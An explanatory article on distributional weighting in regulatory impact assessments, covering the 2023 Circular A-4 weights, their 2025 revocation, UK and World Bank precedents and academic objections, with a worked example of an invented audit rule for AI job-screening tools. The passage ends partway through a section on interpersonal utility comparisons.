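# Distributional weighting in regulatory impact assessments of AI rules

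## What a regulatory impact assessment adds up

A regulatory impact assessment is the official analysis of a proposed rule's expected effects. Officials write it before a government adopts the rule or sends it to lawmakers, and in the United States they call it a regulatory impact analysis. It usually centers on a cost-benefit analysis, which expresses the effects in money and subtracts costs from benefits. Most of these analyses count a dollar the same no matter who gains or loses it. With distributional weighting, the analyst instead multiplies each group's gains and losses by a number before adding them, so that a dollar to a poorer person counts for more. The choice matters for rules on artificial intelligence because their costs often fall on a few identifiable firms, while the harms they aim to prevent reach large publics or people not yet born.

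### Who has to write one

Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* traces the general duty in the United States to Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. The order requires federal agencies to assess the costs, benefits and other impacts of their major regulations. A rule generally counts as significant if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to materially harm a sector or jobs, according to an official summary reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Executive Order 12866*. Agencies must send significant rules for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

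For three decades, independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission were exempt from regulatory review under Executive Order 12866. President Trump made them subject to it in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. The 1993 instruction on how to choose between alternatives remains in place, as the consolidated text in Regulation Writers' *EO12866 amended by EO14215* shows.

Circular A-4 is OMB's guidance to agencies on how to do regulatory impact analysis. OMB issued it in 2003 and revised it in November 2023 to let agencies use distributional weights. The Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025 and restored the 2003 text.

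The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, follows its own Better Regulation rules, made up of guidelines and a longer toolbox. The European Ombudsman describes impact assessments and wide consultation as key elements of these rules. According to the Commission's *Impact assessments* page, an impact assessment report must cover environmental, social and economic impacts, including those on small firms and competitiveness, and describe "who will be affected by the initiative and how". An internal panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, checks the quality of draft reports.

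A US agency assesses a regulation it writes under an existing law, so an act of Congress on AI would need no such analysis. In the EU, the European Commission assesses the proposed law itself, but the European Parliament and the Council of member states then amend it. The Commission complains in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) that Parliament has stopped assessing any of its own amendments, though it used to assess some, and that the Council has never assessed its own. An EU assessment can therefore describe a law that differs from the one that takes effect.

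Under that April 2026 document, the Commission will also start each assessment from a "matrix of key impacts" and assess targeted changes to existing laws more lightly than major new laws. In cases of extreme urgency, the responsible commissioner may waive the usual steps, provided that staff publish an analysis, including a cost-benefit analysis, within three months of the proposal.

Critics expect the changes to weaken the system. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, reports in *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) that a Commission official promised more impact assessments. The group objects that the definition of urgency remains broad and that nobody has explained what the matrix would change in practice. The second complaint looks fair, since the Commission says the matrix is meant to focus on significant impacts but gives no test for which impacts qualify. An effect that is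 tiny for each person could be excluded before anyone has added it up across everyone affected.

### The steps, on an invented example

Suppose a government proposes that the six vendors of AI tools for screening job applicants must audit those tools every year. The audits cost $120 million a year in total, and the vendors' owners, whose household incomes are around $200,000, bear all of it. Each year 4 million people with household incomes around $50,000 apply for jobs through the tools. Each gains protection against wrongful rejection worth $20, or $80 million in total. The numbers are made up, and the example leaves out complications such as higher prices for employers.

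The analyst first forecasts the world without the rule, called the baseline, and counts only differences from it. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) tells officials to treat all costs and benefits of a new law as additional to "business as usual". If one of the six vendors already audited its tool every year, the $120 million would exclude its existing spending, and the benefits would exclude the protection its applicants already had. Baselines involve guesswork, so the estimates can be wrong. If employers were about to demand audits anyway, the rule's costs and benefits would both be smaller.

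The next step is to list the options. Under Executive Order 12866 (GovInfo), agencies should assess the available alternatives, "including the alternative of not regulating". For the screening tools, these might include an audit every second year, spot checks by a regulator, or a duty to tell applicants that software has rejected them. This step gets little attention but has a lot of influence, because the assessment compares only the options that are listed.

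For each option, the analyst then works out who would act differently and what would follow. The Commission's toolbox sorts costs by type. Vendors would face adjustment costs (engineers changing the software) and administrative costs (filing the reports), and the regulator would face enforcement costs. Indirect costs reach other people through prices or reduced choice. The toolbox also lists "hassle costs", such as needless waiting, but analysts mostly skip these because they are poorly defined. Benefits include gains in health, safety and market efficiency, as well as effects such as the protection of fundamental rights or reduced gender discrimination, which matter in hiring and have no market price.

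Valuation turns the effects into money. The standard measure is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. Economists infer it from behavior, such as the extra rent people pay for a quieter street, or ask about it in surveys. The $20 in the example could be what the average applicant would pay for audits that cut each applicant's chance of wrongly losing a job by one in a thousand. Without identifying who would be spared, the assessment could then estimate that the audits prevent 4,000 wrongful losses a year among 4 million applicants, at an implied value of $20,000 each.

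The total is net benefits, meaning benefits minus costs:

4,000,000 × $20 − $120,000,000 = −$40,000,000 a year

The analyst must also discount effects that arrive in different years before adding them. Here every effect recurs in the same amount each year, so one year is enough.

The last step is to compare benefits with costs. Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011), which President Obama issued to reaffirm the 1993 order, contains two tests for US agencies. An agency should adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs, and it should choose the alternative that maximizes net benefits. A rule that costs $100 million and brings $110 million in benefits passes the first test, but it fails the second if an alternative costs $30 million and brings $45 million, because the alternative has higher net benefits.

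In the example, doing nothing scores zero and the audit rule scores minus $40 million, so the sum favors doing nothing. An agency could still legally adopt the audits if it gave good reasons to think that an unquantified effect, which the assessment describes in words but leaves out of the total, was worth more than $40 million a year. President Reagan's 1981 order required benefits to "outweigh" costs, but President Clinton's order uses "justify" instead, and both Clinton's and President Obama's orders acknowledge that some benefits and costs are difficult to quantify.

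### The test behind the total

A positive total can count in a rule's favor even when some people lose by it, under the potential compensation test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes this test if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. The stricter standard named after Vilfredo Pareto approves only changes that leave nobody worse off, and almost no regulation would meet it.

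The audit rule fails the test because the applicants gain $80 million and would need $120 million to compensate the owners. The owners could pay every applicant $20 to go without the audits and still be $40 million better off than under the rule. The test requires only that such a payment be possible, so applicants don't receive the $20 when the government drops the rule.

The test has had two technical problems since its early days. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that it can approve a change and then approve reversing it, because the change alters what people can afford to pay. The result can also depend on who holds the right at the start. Applicants without audits might pay $20 each to get them. If they had been getting audits for years, it would be more natural to measure how much money they would accept to give them up, and people often name a higher figure for that. If that figure were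 above $30 per applicant, the total for keeping the audits would be positive.

### Why an unweighted total is a choice

Willingness to pay depends on income. For an applicant household earning $50,000, $20 is 0.04 percent of annual income. If the same 4 million applicants had household incomes of $200,000 and would give up the same share, each would pay $80. The benefits would rise to $320 million and the net total to plus $200 million, even though the software, the audits and the number of wrongful rejections would be the same.

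The reversal does not depend on the assumption that willingness to pay is strictly proportional to income. The total reaches zero when willingness to pay is $30 per applicant, and households with four times the income reach that amount if their willingness to pay rises by only about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of extra income.

Adding up costs and benefits without weights still involves a judgment about people, because counting every dollar equally gives the preferences of people with more money more influence on the result. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, a paper from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, presents this as a bias against people on lower incomes. Defenders of the unweighted sum accept that it has this effect but usually answer that taxes and government benefits are a better way to deal with inequality.

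US agencies already depart from individual willingness to pay when they value preventing deaths. They generally put the same money value on each expected death prevented, whatever the income of the person at risk, though richer people pay more for safety. An analyst who treated the screening tools the same way would replace the applicants' own $20 with an average for the whole population, and an average of $30 would be enough to erase the deficit.

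Counting all dollars equally has its clearest effect on transfers, which move money from one party to another without using up resources and so cancel out in the total. In a comment letter to the White House, Equitable Growth (2023) gave the example of the Labor Department's overtime rule. Extending overtime pay to more workers moves money from employers to employees, so the higher wages do not count as benefits. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the cost-benefit analysis OIRA requires gives no useful guidance on many tax and transfer rules because it ignores their distributional goals.

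The audit rule uses auditors' working hours, which are a real cost to society, so it is not a pure transfer. If the government instead made vendors pay damages to people the software had wrongly rejected, the vendors' losses and the recipients' gains would cancel. Unless the threat of damages led vendors to make fewer errors, only the cost of the paperwork would remain, and the total would be negative no matter how deserving the recipients were.

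### Describing who gains and loses, and weighting it

A distributional analysis describes who gains and who loses, without changing the total. For the audits it could be as short as this:

| Group | Household income | Effect on each | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of 6 vendors | around $200,000 | −$20 million per vendor, on average | −$120 million |
| 4 million applicants | around $50,000 | +$20 per applicant | +$80 million |
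| Everyone | | | −$40 million |

The table includes both concentrated effects, which are large for each of a few parties, and diffuse effects, which are small for each of very many. The average vendor loses $20 million a year, while each applicant gains $20. The Commission's toolbox describes this as a common pattern in regulation, with costs often concentrated on a specific group and benefits that emerge over a longer period and may be more society-wide. Concentration is separate from income, so a rule could also put a concentrated cost on a few poor households for the sake of a diffuse gain to the rich. Adding up the effects favors neither kind, because a $20 gain for each of 4 million applicants counts as $80 million. Diffuse effects are at a disadvantage before the addition, since every vendor will write to the regulator about its losses but few applicants will do so over $20.

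A distributional weight, by contrast, changes the total. It multiplies the $80 million and the $120 million by different numbers before the subtraction, so the result may have a different sign. Official texts have gone back and forth on whether distribution belongs in the main sum. Executive Order 12866 lists "distributive impacts" and "equity" among the things that net benefits include. The 2003 circular nonetheless left distribution out. It called the alternative with the largest net benefits, "ignoring distributional effects", the most efficient one, but added that efficiency may not be the only or the overriding aim of a policy. The White House's *Draft Circular A-4* (2023) rewrote the passage to include distributional impacts in the benefits and costs, and called the result an indication of the largest improvement in welfare.

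The Commission's toolbox calls for a description of both the net effect on society and the effects on individual groups, but not for weights. In *Advice on Guidance*, a peer reviewer of the American draft similarly recommended that agencies base their primary estimates on conventional market values and offer weighted estimates only as a supplement, because a single combined number could hide both how efficient a rule is and whom it helps. For the audits, the assessment would report the conventional estimate of minus $40 million first, with the weighted figure beside it.

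## Distributional weights and the 2023 Circular A-4

To put a weighted figure beside the minus $40 million, an analyst has to decide how much more a dollar is worth to an applicant household on $50,000 than to an owner household on $200,000. In the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, OMB offered agencies a formula for this:

w = (group's median income ÷ US median income)^(−1.4)

The analyst sorts the people a rule affects into income groups, estimates each group's net gain in ordinary dollars, multiplies it by the group's weight w, and adds up the results. A group at the national median has a weight of one, and poorer groups have higher weights than richer ones. Applying the formula, which OMB put in a footnote, can reverse the result of an assessment.

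### Deriving the weight

The derivation starts from a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's well-being into one ranking of outcomes. The simplest such rule adds up everyone's well-being, which economists call utility, and counts each person's equally:

W = u(y₁) + u(y₂) + … + u(yₙ)

Here y₁ is the first person's income, y₂ the second's and so on, and u is a function that turns income into utility. The formula uses the same u for everyone, so two people with the same income count as equally well off.

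Utility rises with income, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. OMB also had to assume how fast the value of a dollar declines. It chose a function in which every 1 percent rise in income lowers the value of an extra dollar by the same percentage. That percentage is the elasticity of marginal utility, written ε, and the value of an extra dollar at income y is then

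u′(y) = y^(−ε)

Doubling a household's income halves the value it gets from an extra dollar if the elasticity is 1, and divides that value by about 2.6 if the elasticity is 1.4.

Now suppose that a rule changes the first person's income by a small amount Δ₁, the second person's by Δ₂ and so on. Total welfare changes by roughly

ΔW = Δ₁ × y₁^(−ε) + Δ₂ × y₂^(−ε) + … + Δₙ × yₙ^(−ε)

This total is in units of utility, which are hard to interpret. Dividing it by the utility a median-income household gets from an extra dollar converts it into dollars as that household values them. Each person's gain or loss is then multiplied by (y ÷ median income)^(−ε), and setting ε to 1.4 gives OMB's weight.

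The shortcut is accurate when each change is small relative to income. If 100,000 owner households share the $120 million audit bill, each loses $1,200 a year, or 0.6 percent of its income, and the shortcut understates the welfare loss by less than half a percent. It would be much less accurate for a rule that eliminated a household's income.

Setting ε to zero gives every dollar a weight of one, which produces the ordinary sum. In its April 2023 draft, OMB (2023) therefore called this sum "traditionally-weighted" and described the usual term, "unweighted", as inaccurate. With an elasticity of 1.4, the welfare function above produces the ordinary sum only if the analyst counts an owner's utility about seven times as heavily as an applicant's.

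With a US median household income of $75,000, close to the actual figure for 2022, the formula gives these weights:

| Household income | Weight | Benefit needed to justify $1 of cost to median-income households |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 | $0.21 |
| $50,000 | 1.76 | $0.57 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | $1.00 |
| $100,000 | 0.67 | $1.50 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | $3.95 |
| $400,000 | 0.10 | $10.42 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.03 | $37.58 |

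The weights fall so quickly as income rises that a dollar lost by a household earning $1 million counts for less than three cents. A cost that falls only on very rich owners therefore adds almost nothing to the total. This matters for AI rules because founders, early staff and wealthy investors hold much of the value of the leading companies, though pension funds hold some of it for ordinary savers.

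### The job-screening audits with weights

The applicants' weight is 1.76, so their $80 million of benefits becomes about $141 million. The owners' weight is 0.25, so their $120 million of costs becomes about $30 million:

$141 million − $30 million = +$111 million a year

The unweighted net benefit was minus $40 million, but very little weighting is needed to make it positive. The $80 million in benefits offsets the $120 million in costs when a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to an applicant household as to an owner household. The owners have four times the applicants' income, so the break-even elasticity solves 4^ε = 1.5, which gives about 0.29. The rule therefore raises welfare if the value of a dollar falls by at least 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of extra income.

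That calculation assumes that the vendors' owners bear the whole cost. Economists call the final distribution of a cost its incidence, and the party that first pays a cost often doesn't bear all of it. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) gives the example of a manufacturer that passes part of a cost on to customers through higher prices, while its owners and workers bear the rest. OMB told agencies to account for uncertainty about incidence and, if they couldn't quantify incidence, to describe qualitatively which groups a rule was likely to affect most.

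Suppose that the vendors raise their prices by the full cost of the audits, and that the extra cost ends up with employers' customers, whose household incomes are around the national median of $75,000. The cost now has a weight of one:

$141 million − $120 million = +$21 million a year

The break-even elasticity in this case is exactly 1.0, well within the range of published estimates. Applicants could also bear the cost if employers responded to more expensive software by offering lower starting pay. The costs and benefits would then have the same weight, and the rule would look worse with weights than without them. The table below gives the net total, in millions of dollars a year, for each of these cases at several elasticities.

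| Who finally pays the $120 million | ε = 0 (ordinary sum) | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' owners, on $200,000 | −40 | +35 | +75 | +111 |
| Employers' customers, on $75,000 | −40 | −18 | 0 | +21 |
| Applicants themselves, on $50,000 | −40 | −51 | −60 | −71 |

In this example, who bears the cost matters about as much as the elasticity. Cutting the elasticity from 1.4 to 0.6 while owners pay lowers the weighted total by about $75 million, and shifting the cost from owners to customers at an elasticity of 1.4 lowers it by about $90 million. At 1.4, the rule fails if the households that bear the cost have incomes below about $67,000. The unweighted total doesn't depend on who pays, so an agency can calculate it without good data on incidence.

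Taxes complicate incidence further. In a footnote to the draft, OMB gave the example of a rule that raises a group's wages by $100, of which the group pays $20 in tax. The analyst should credit the group with $80 and the government with $20. The audit vendors would deduct their new costs from taxable profit, so the Treasury would bear about $25 million of the $120 million at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. OMB acknowledged that the right weight for government money depends on where the money comes from or what it would have paid for, and that agencies often can't know this. If government money gets a weight of one, the audit rule's total falls from $111 million to about $92 million. OMB also noted that agencies would have to alter the approach for rules with an international scope, and the owners of an AI vendor may well live abroad.

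The results also depend on how finely the analyst divides the groups. If half the applicants had household incomes of $25,000 and the other half $75,000, the midpoint would still be $50,000, but weighting the halves separately would give benefits of about $226 million instead of $141 million, because the poorer half would have a weight of 4.66. OMB told agencies that, other things being equal, finer detail makes a weighted estimate more informative.

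Weights also change the treatment of transfers. Suppose the vendors paid $100 million a year in damages to wrongly rejected applicants instead of auditing their tools. Excluding paperwork costs, the unweighted net benefit would be zero. The weighted net benefit would be about $151 million, because the applicants' gain counts as $176 million and the owners' loss as $25 million. OMB let agencies leave both sides of a transfer out of an unweighted sum, but required them to count both sides when they used weights.

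### What agencies could do with the weights

OMB presented the formula as one practical approach. An agency could skip weights, supplement the unweighted estimate with a weighted one, or make the weighted estimate primary. If it used weights, it had to apply the same ones to benefits and costs, disclose them, and still report the unweighted total. It could define groups by lifetime income or spending instead of annual income if it had the data.

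OMB also let agencies decide whether to analyze distribution at all. In its *Preamble* (2023) to the draft, OMB explained that it had considered requiring a distributional analysis for certain types of rules but decided against it because some rules have no important distributional effects, the analysis can be complex, and agencies have few staff to do it. OMB expected an agency that chose to analyze distribution to do so for every alternative, as far as its data and resources allowed.

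The circular's list of possible groups included race, sex, disability, occupation, region and firm size as well as income, but its weighting formula used only income. If the screening tools wrongly rejected disabled applicants most often, an agency could describe this in its distributional analysis, but the weighted total would change only if those applicants had lower incomes than the others. For AI rules aimed at discrimination, the weighted total therefore leaves out much of what the rules are meant to achieve.

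*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the weighting provisions changed little between the April 2023 draft and the final version in November. OMB kept the formula, the elasticity of 1.4 and the freedom to make the weighted estimate primary. It added that agencies should not treat a weighted estimate as primary if it was less informative about a rule's effects on welfare than the ordinary estimate. It also added the advice on finer detail and a footnote that let agencies use another elasticity if it suited a particular analysis better, and it dropped separate reporting as the default for transfers. These changes gave agencies more reasons to depart from the formula without strengthening the weights.

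The final text gave incidence more prominence. In the April draft, the middle of OMB's instructions for producing a distributional analysis mentioned that a manufacturer might pass on its costs. In November, OMB moved the point to the start of the section on distribution and told agencies that the question of who finally gains and pays "warrants close attention". Judging by the audit example, that was a sensible change.

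### How OMB arrived at 1.4

OMB drew on four kinds of evidence about how quickly extra money loses its value, which it set out in the preamble:

| Kind of evidence | What researchers measure | Estimates of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | How much people give up to avoid uncertain income | 0.7 (labor supply), 1.2–1.8 (insurance), 3–4 (stock market) |
| Life satisfaction | How reported happiness changes with income | 1.20, 1.39 |
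| Timing of spending | How willing people are to move spending between years | 1.7 |
| Value of a statistical life | How payment for safety rises with income | 0.5–0.6, 0.5–0.7, 1.44 |

Each method estimates the elasticity from different evidence. If an extra dollar loses value quickly as a person's income rises, that person will pay a lot to insure against a fall in income, because the dollars at risk are worth more when income is low. For the same reason, that person will try to keep spending even from year to year. The life satisfaction surveys compare how happy people at different incomes say they are. Treating all of these as estimates of one elasticity assumes that a single number governs choices about risk, choices about time and comparisons between rich and poor people.

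OMB took the midpoint of each range and averaged the nine estimates, which gives 1.4. It acknowledged that a different choice of studies would produce a different average. Dropping the stock market study, the obvious outlier, lowers the average to about 1.1. At that value, the audit rule still gains about $87 million if the owners pay, but only about $7 million if median-income customers do. However, the median of the nine estimates is 1.39, so the 1.4 figure depends less on that one study than the drop in the average suggests.

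Outside opinion was close to OMB's figure of 1.4. The preamble cites a survey of about 200 experts on discounting, whose mean answer was 1.35, and a working paper by Daniel Acland and David Greenberg that recommended 1.5, with tests at 1.3 and 1.7. According to Febrizio and colleagues, OMB defended 1.4 in November on the grounds that it rested on the most comprehensive and up-to-date survey of the literature and was robust to modeling choices. The evidence supports a value between 1 and 2 better than it supports zero, but 1.4 is the middle of a wide range. Under the audit rule, the choice of value within that range matters a great deal if customers bear the cost, but little if the owners do.

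### Why the weights left out deaths

OMB told agencies not to apply the weights to reductions in the risk of death if they valued all such reductions using the same value of a statistical life. This is the dollar value placed on preventing one expected death, and agencies typically set it at around $12 million.

Suppose willingness to pay for safety is proportional to income raised to the power η. A person with four times the income would then pay 4^η times as much for the same reduction in risk, and the weight divides that person's dollars by 4^ε. If η and ε are equal, the two effects cancel and everyone's safety counts the same, as it does when an agency uses one figure for everybody. OMB therefore treated the uniform figure as already weighted. Bressler, who studied how to value deaths from climate change, similarly concluded that a uniform value implicitly applies welfare weights to early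 deaths.

Weighting the uniform figure again would count income twice. Preventing a death in a household on $25,000 would be worth about $56 million, and preventing one in a household on $1 million would be worth about $320,000. The same is true of any population average. Replacing the applicants' own $20 with a national average of $30 already corrects for their lower incomes, so multiplying the $30 by 1.76 would correct for them twice.

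The cancellation is exact only if the two elasticities are equal, which OMB's own evidence leaves in doubt. Two of its three estimates of how willingness to pay for safety rises with income were near 0.6, and the Transportation Department uses 1.0 when it projects its value of preventing a death into future years. With elasticities of 0.6 for safety and 1.4 for money, consistent weighting would value preventing a death in a household on $25,000 at about 2.4 times the figure for a median household. The uniform value is therefore probably a partial weighting. Its advantage is that agencies had long used it, and few officials would want to defend putting different values on the lives of rich and poor people.

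The exemption would matter for AI rules on medical software or self-driving cars. If the same owners had to spend $120 million a year on audits that prevent deaths, and each death prevented were valued at $12 million, the audits would have to prevent 10 deaths a year to break even without weights. Weighting reduces the cost to about $30 million but leaves the value of each death prevented unchanged, so the audits would break even at between two and three deaths a year.

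### Earlier weights in Britain and at the World Bank

The UK Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, taxes and regulation, included weights long before the American circular did. The 2003 edition assumed an elasticity of about 1, so that the value of an extra pound halves when income doubles. Later editions use 1.3, which the British government bases on work by the economists Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell. They estimated 1.26 across six surveys of happiness and life satisfaction, and 1.20 from the one survey that covered only the United States.

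Like OMB, the Green Book calculates the weight by dividing median income by the group's income and raising the result to a power, which it sets at 1.3. It uses after-tax household income, adjusted for the household's size and makeup. OMB told analysts to consider how to account for household size but did not prescribe a method. The adjustment can be large, since $50,000 goes much further for a single applicant than for a family of five.

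Without that adjustment, the British elasticity gives the applicants in the audit example a weight of 1.69 and the owners 0.28. The rule's weighted net benefit is about $102 million if the owners pay and about $16 million if median-income customers do. With the 2003 edition's elasticity of 1, the second figure would be exactly zero. Switching between the British and American elasticities therefore changes the result much less than switching from either one to the ordinary unweighted sum.

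The World Bank's experience is less encouraging for supporters of weights. In *Economic Analysis of Projects* (1975), the Bank economists Lyn Squire and Herman van der Tak recommended counting gains to poorer people more heavily when choosing development projects, using the same kind of constant-elasticity formula. They measured everything in units of government income, so analysts had to decide how much public money was worth relative to private spending, a question OMB later left open. Bank staff seldom applied the weights to real projects and had largely given them up by the 1980s. The method needed data on who would gain from a dam or a road, and a weighted rate of return was hard to compare with the ordinary rate that borrowers and lenders understood.

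### Whether agencies used the American weights

Before 2023, US agencies did little distributional analysis. OMB's preamble cites a study of 24 economically significant rules, of which a few gave some information about health gains to particular groups, often children, and none estimated net benefits by group. OIRA's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (2023) gives this lack of analysis as a reason for the more detailed guidance. To use the weights, an agency would first have had to estimate net benefits for each income group, which the formula requires.

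The revised circular applied to proposed, interim final and direct final rules from March 1, 2024, and to other final rules from January 1, 2025, according to OMB's *Regulatory Matters*. OMB asked agencies to follow it sooner where they could. President Trump ordered its revocation on January 31, 2025, so it applied to proposed rules for only 11 months and to most final rules for one month. It is unclear whether any agency published a weighted estimate in that time, but any that did was an exception.

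The Commerce Department published at least two rules specifically about advanced AI during those 11 months. In September 2024 it proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models to report to it regularly on their training runs, security and safety tests. In January 2025 it issued an interim final rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips and of some models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the export rule. The circular covered both types of rule, but it is unclear whether officials assessed either one under its provisions on distribution.

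The weights would probably have had little effect on these two rules. Both were meant mainly to protect national security, which agencies rarely express in dollars, and weights apply only to dollar amounts. If the assessment of the job-screening audits described the applicants' gains in words and priced only the vendors' costs, weighting would reduce the rule's net cost from $120 million to $30 million but still leave it with a net cost.

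### Revocation and the return to the 2003 text

In Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, President Trump directed OMB to revoke the November 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The order is better known for requiring agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. Robinson dates the rescission to January 2025, probably because the order was issued that month, and Febrizio and colleagues date it to February, after OMB had acted.

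OMB put a draft of the circular through public comment and peer review, then released the final text with a long document explaining its decisions and responding to the comments and reviews. The order revoked the circular without a comment period or peer review, and contained no analysis of where the revised guidance was wrong. It removed the weights along with unrelated provisions, such as the advice to include a prominent summary table of important unquantified effects. That advice would have been useful for AI rules whatever one thinks of weights.

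This is a fair complaint about how the government treats evidence, but it doesn't show that the revocation was unlawful. Presidents can generally withdraw guidance, such as the circular, without consulting the public. The restored text had also gone through public comment and peer review in 2003. But it was two decades old, and nobody had to explain why its evidence should replace the newer evidence.

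US agencies have had no official income weights since then. Under the 2003 text, agencies should describe distributional effects separately, so that decision makers can consider them alongside efficiency. When those effects seem important, agencies should also quantify them as far as possible for each alternative. For the audits, an agency could publish the table of owners' losses and applicants' gains, but its main total would be minus $40 million. The agency could still choose the audits under Executive Order 12866 and give the distribution as a reason. The 2003 text would now also govern an analysis by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices and could plausibly write such a rule.

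Some economists have kept working on the 2023 provisions. In *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) examined the provisions' modeling and data problems to inform future revisions of the circular. In November 2025, Equitable Growth was still arguing that weights are practical to use. A future administration could restore the formula as quickly as this one removed it, but agencies using it would still need to estimate who gains and who ultimately pays.

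## Arguments for and against weighting

The argument for a future administration restoring the weights has three premises: an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's, analysts can compare different people's well-being at least roughly, and policy should raise total well-being. If all three are true, a sum that counts every dollar equally measures the wrong thing, and analysts should weight the dollars before adding them up.

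Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, give the example of a policy that brings a corporate attorney $100 and costs a custodian $90. Without weights, the policy has a net benefit of $10. But if the attorney has four times the custodian's income and the elasticity of marginal utility of income is 1.4, the attorney's $100 gain is equivalent to a gain of about $14 for the custodian, far less than the custodian's $90 loss.

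Some defenders of unweighted cost-benefit analysis argue that gains and losses even out over many policies, so that every group comes out ahead. Acland and Greenberg reply that the errors don't cancel, because they all favor the rich. If two policies have the same effect on total well-being, the unweighted sum is higher for the one that benefits the rich.

Liscow and Sunstein extend the debate to government funding in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis*. Suppose a disaster agency can spend $10 million to protect either 50 houses worth $210,000 each or 100 houses worth $90,000 each. The first project has benefits of $10.5 million and passes a benefit-cost test. The second has benefits of $9 million and fails, although it protects twice as many families.

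Critics dispute every step of the argument, and many also dispute its unstated assumption that regulation is a sensible way to deal with inequality.

### How fast a dollar loses its value

Economists generally agree that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, but they disagree about how fast its value falls (the elasticity of marginal utility) and whether anyone can measure this. Acland and Greenberg pooled 1,727 estimates from 158 studies and found an average elasticity of 1.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.04. At 1.61, a household a quarter of the way up the US income distribution ($44,250 in 2021) has a weight of 2.51, and one three quarters of the way up ($128,000) has a weight of 0.45. Acland and Greenberg think this range is narrow enough for economists to agree on. They also treat the choice of elasticity as a technical one for analysts, because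 it depends on people's own preferences.

In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, the Vanderbilt economist Viscusi, one of OMB's peer reviewers, called the weights arbitrary and urged OMB to drop them. He objected that the circular gives no basis for 1.4 and sends readers to a separate document, which doesn't explain why OMB chose the studies it used or how it combined them. This is partly unfair, because the preamble to the draft lists nine estimates that average 1.4. But OMB never gave a convincing reason for using those nine, and it should have, because an official figure like this can reverse the result of an assessment.

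Viscusi also applies the weights to property, assuming that every household owns a house worth one year's income. Under the 2023 formula, a $25,000 house counts as about $116,400, and a $1 million house counts as about $27,000. Viscusi considers it wasteful to spend up to $116,400 on saving the cheaper house. The people paying for the protection could instead give its owner $70,700 in cash, which would leave both the owner and themselves $45,700 better off. But if nobody makes that payment, the choice is between saving the house and losing it.

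In another of his examples, the weights hurt poor households that have rich neighbors. A $400,000 house and a $50,000 house stand on the same block, and each faces a 1 in 100 risk of destruction. The weighted value of protection is $384 for the first house and $882 for the second, an average of $633. If both houses were worth $50,000, the average would be $882, so the block becomes less worth protecting when a rich household moves in. Without weights, protection is worth an average of $2,250 per house on the mixed block and $500 on the poor one. The weights therefore help poor households that live near each other but remove the advantage of living near an expensive house.

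Both of Viscusi's examples depend on an elasticity above 1. Each house is worth one year of its owner's income, so at an elasticity of exactly 1 all the houses would count the same, and below 1 the expensive ones would count for more. Someone who finds the examples absurd therefore has a reason to doubt an elasticity of 1.4, but not to choose zero, which would mean no weighting. The examples may not be absurd, since losing a house worth a year's income probably does more damage to a household on $25,000 than to a richer one with more to fall back on.

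Hammitt (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics. People's choices show which outcomes they prefer, but not by how much. Suppose someone would accept $100,000 for certain in place of a coin flip between $50,000 and $200,000, which would pay $125,000 on average. Economists usually infer from this that the person's elasticity is 1. But the person could make the same choice because they dislike gambling, even if extra money adds to their well-being at a quite different rate.

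The other methods each have their own assumption:

- Happiness surveys measure the elasticity only if each step on a scale from 0 to 10 means the same amount of well-being to everyone.
- Spending patterns over time have the same flaw as gambles, since people may like steady spending for its own sake.
- Estimates from tax rates assume that governments set taxes to maximize social welfare.
- Estimates from what people pay for safety assume that a small gain in survival is worth the same to everyone.

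Hammitt concludes that officials have to choose weights by judgment, and rejects Acland and Greenberg's view that the elasticity is a technical matter. Adler and the philosopher John Broome avoid part of the problem by assuming that people are neutral toward risk in well-being, so that their choices between gambles reveal well-being. This assumption is defensible, but no experiment could confirm it.

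Hammitt seems right about this, but it doesn't favor the ordinary unweighted sum, because assuming an elasticity of zero is also a judgment. How much judgment an official needs depends on the rule. If the vendors' owners pay for the job-screening audits, the official only has to decide whether a dollar is worth at least 1.5 times as much to a household on $50,000 as to one on $200,000. If customers on $75,000 pay, the official has to decide whether the elasticity is above or below 1, which is much harder.

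### Comparing one person with another

Even if analysts knew everyone's elasticity, they would still have to compare how much a dollar means to different people. Banzhaf (2023), in *Distribution and Disputation*, traces the classic objection to the 1930s economist Lionel Robbins. Robbins argued that people can observe how they rank their own options but cannot observe these differences between people, so such comparisons are value judgments with no place in pure science.

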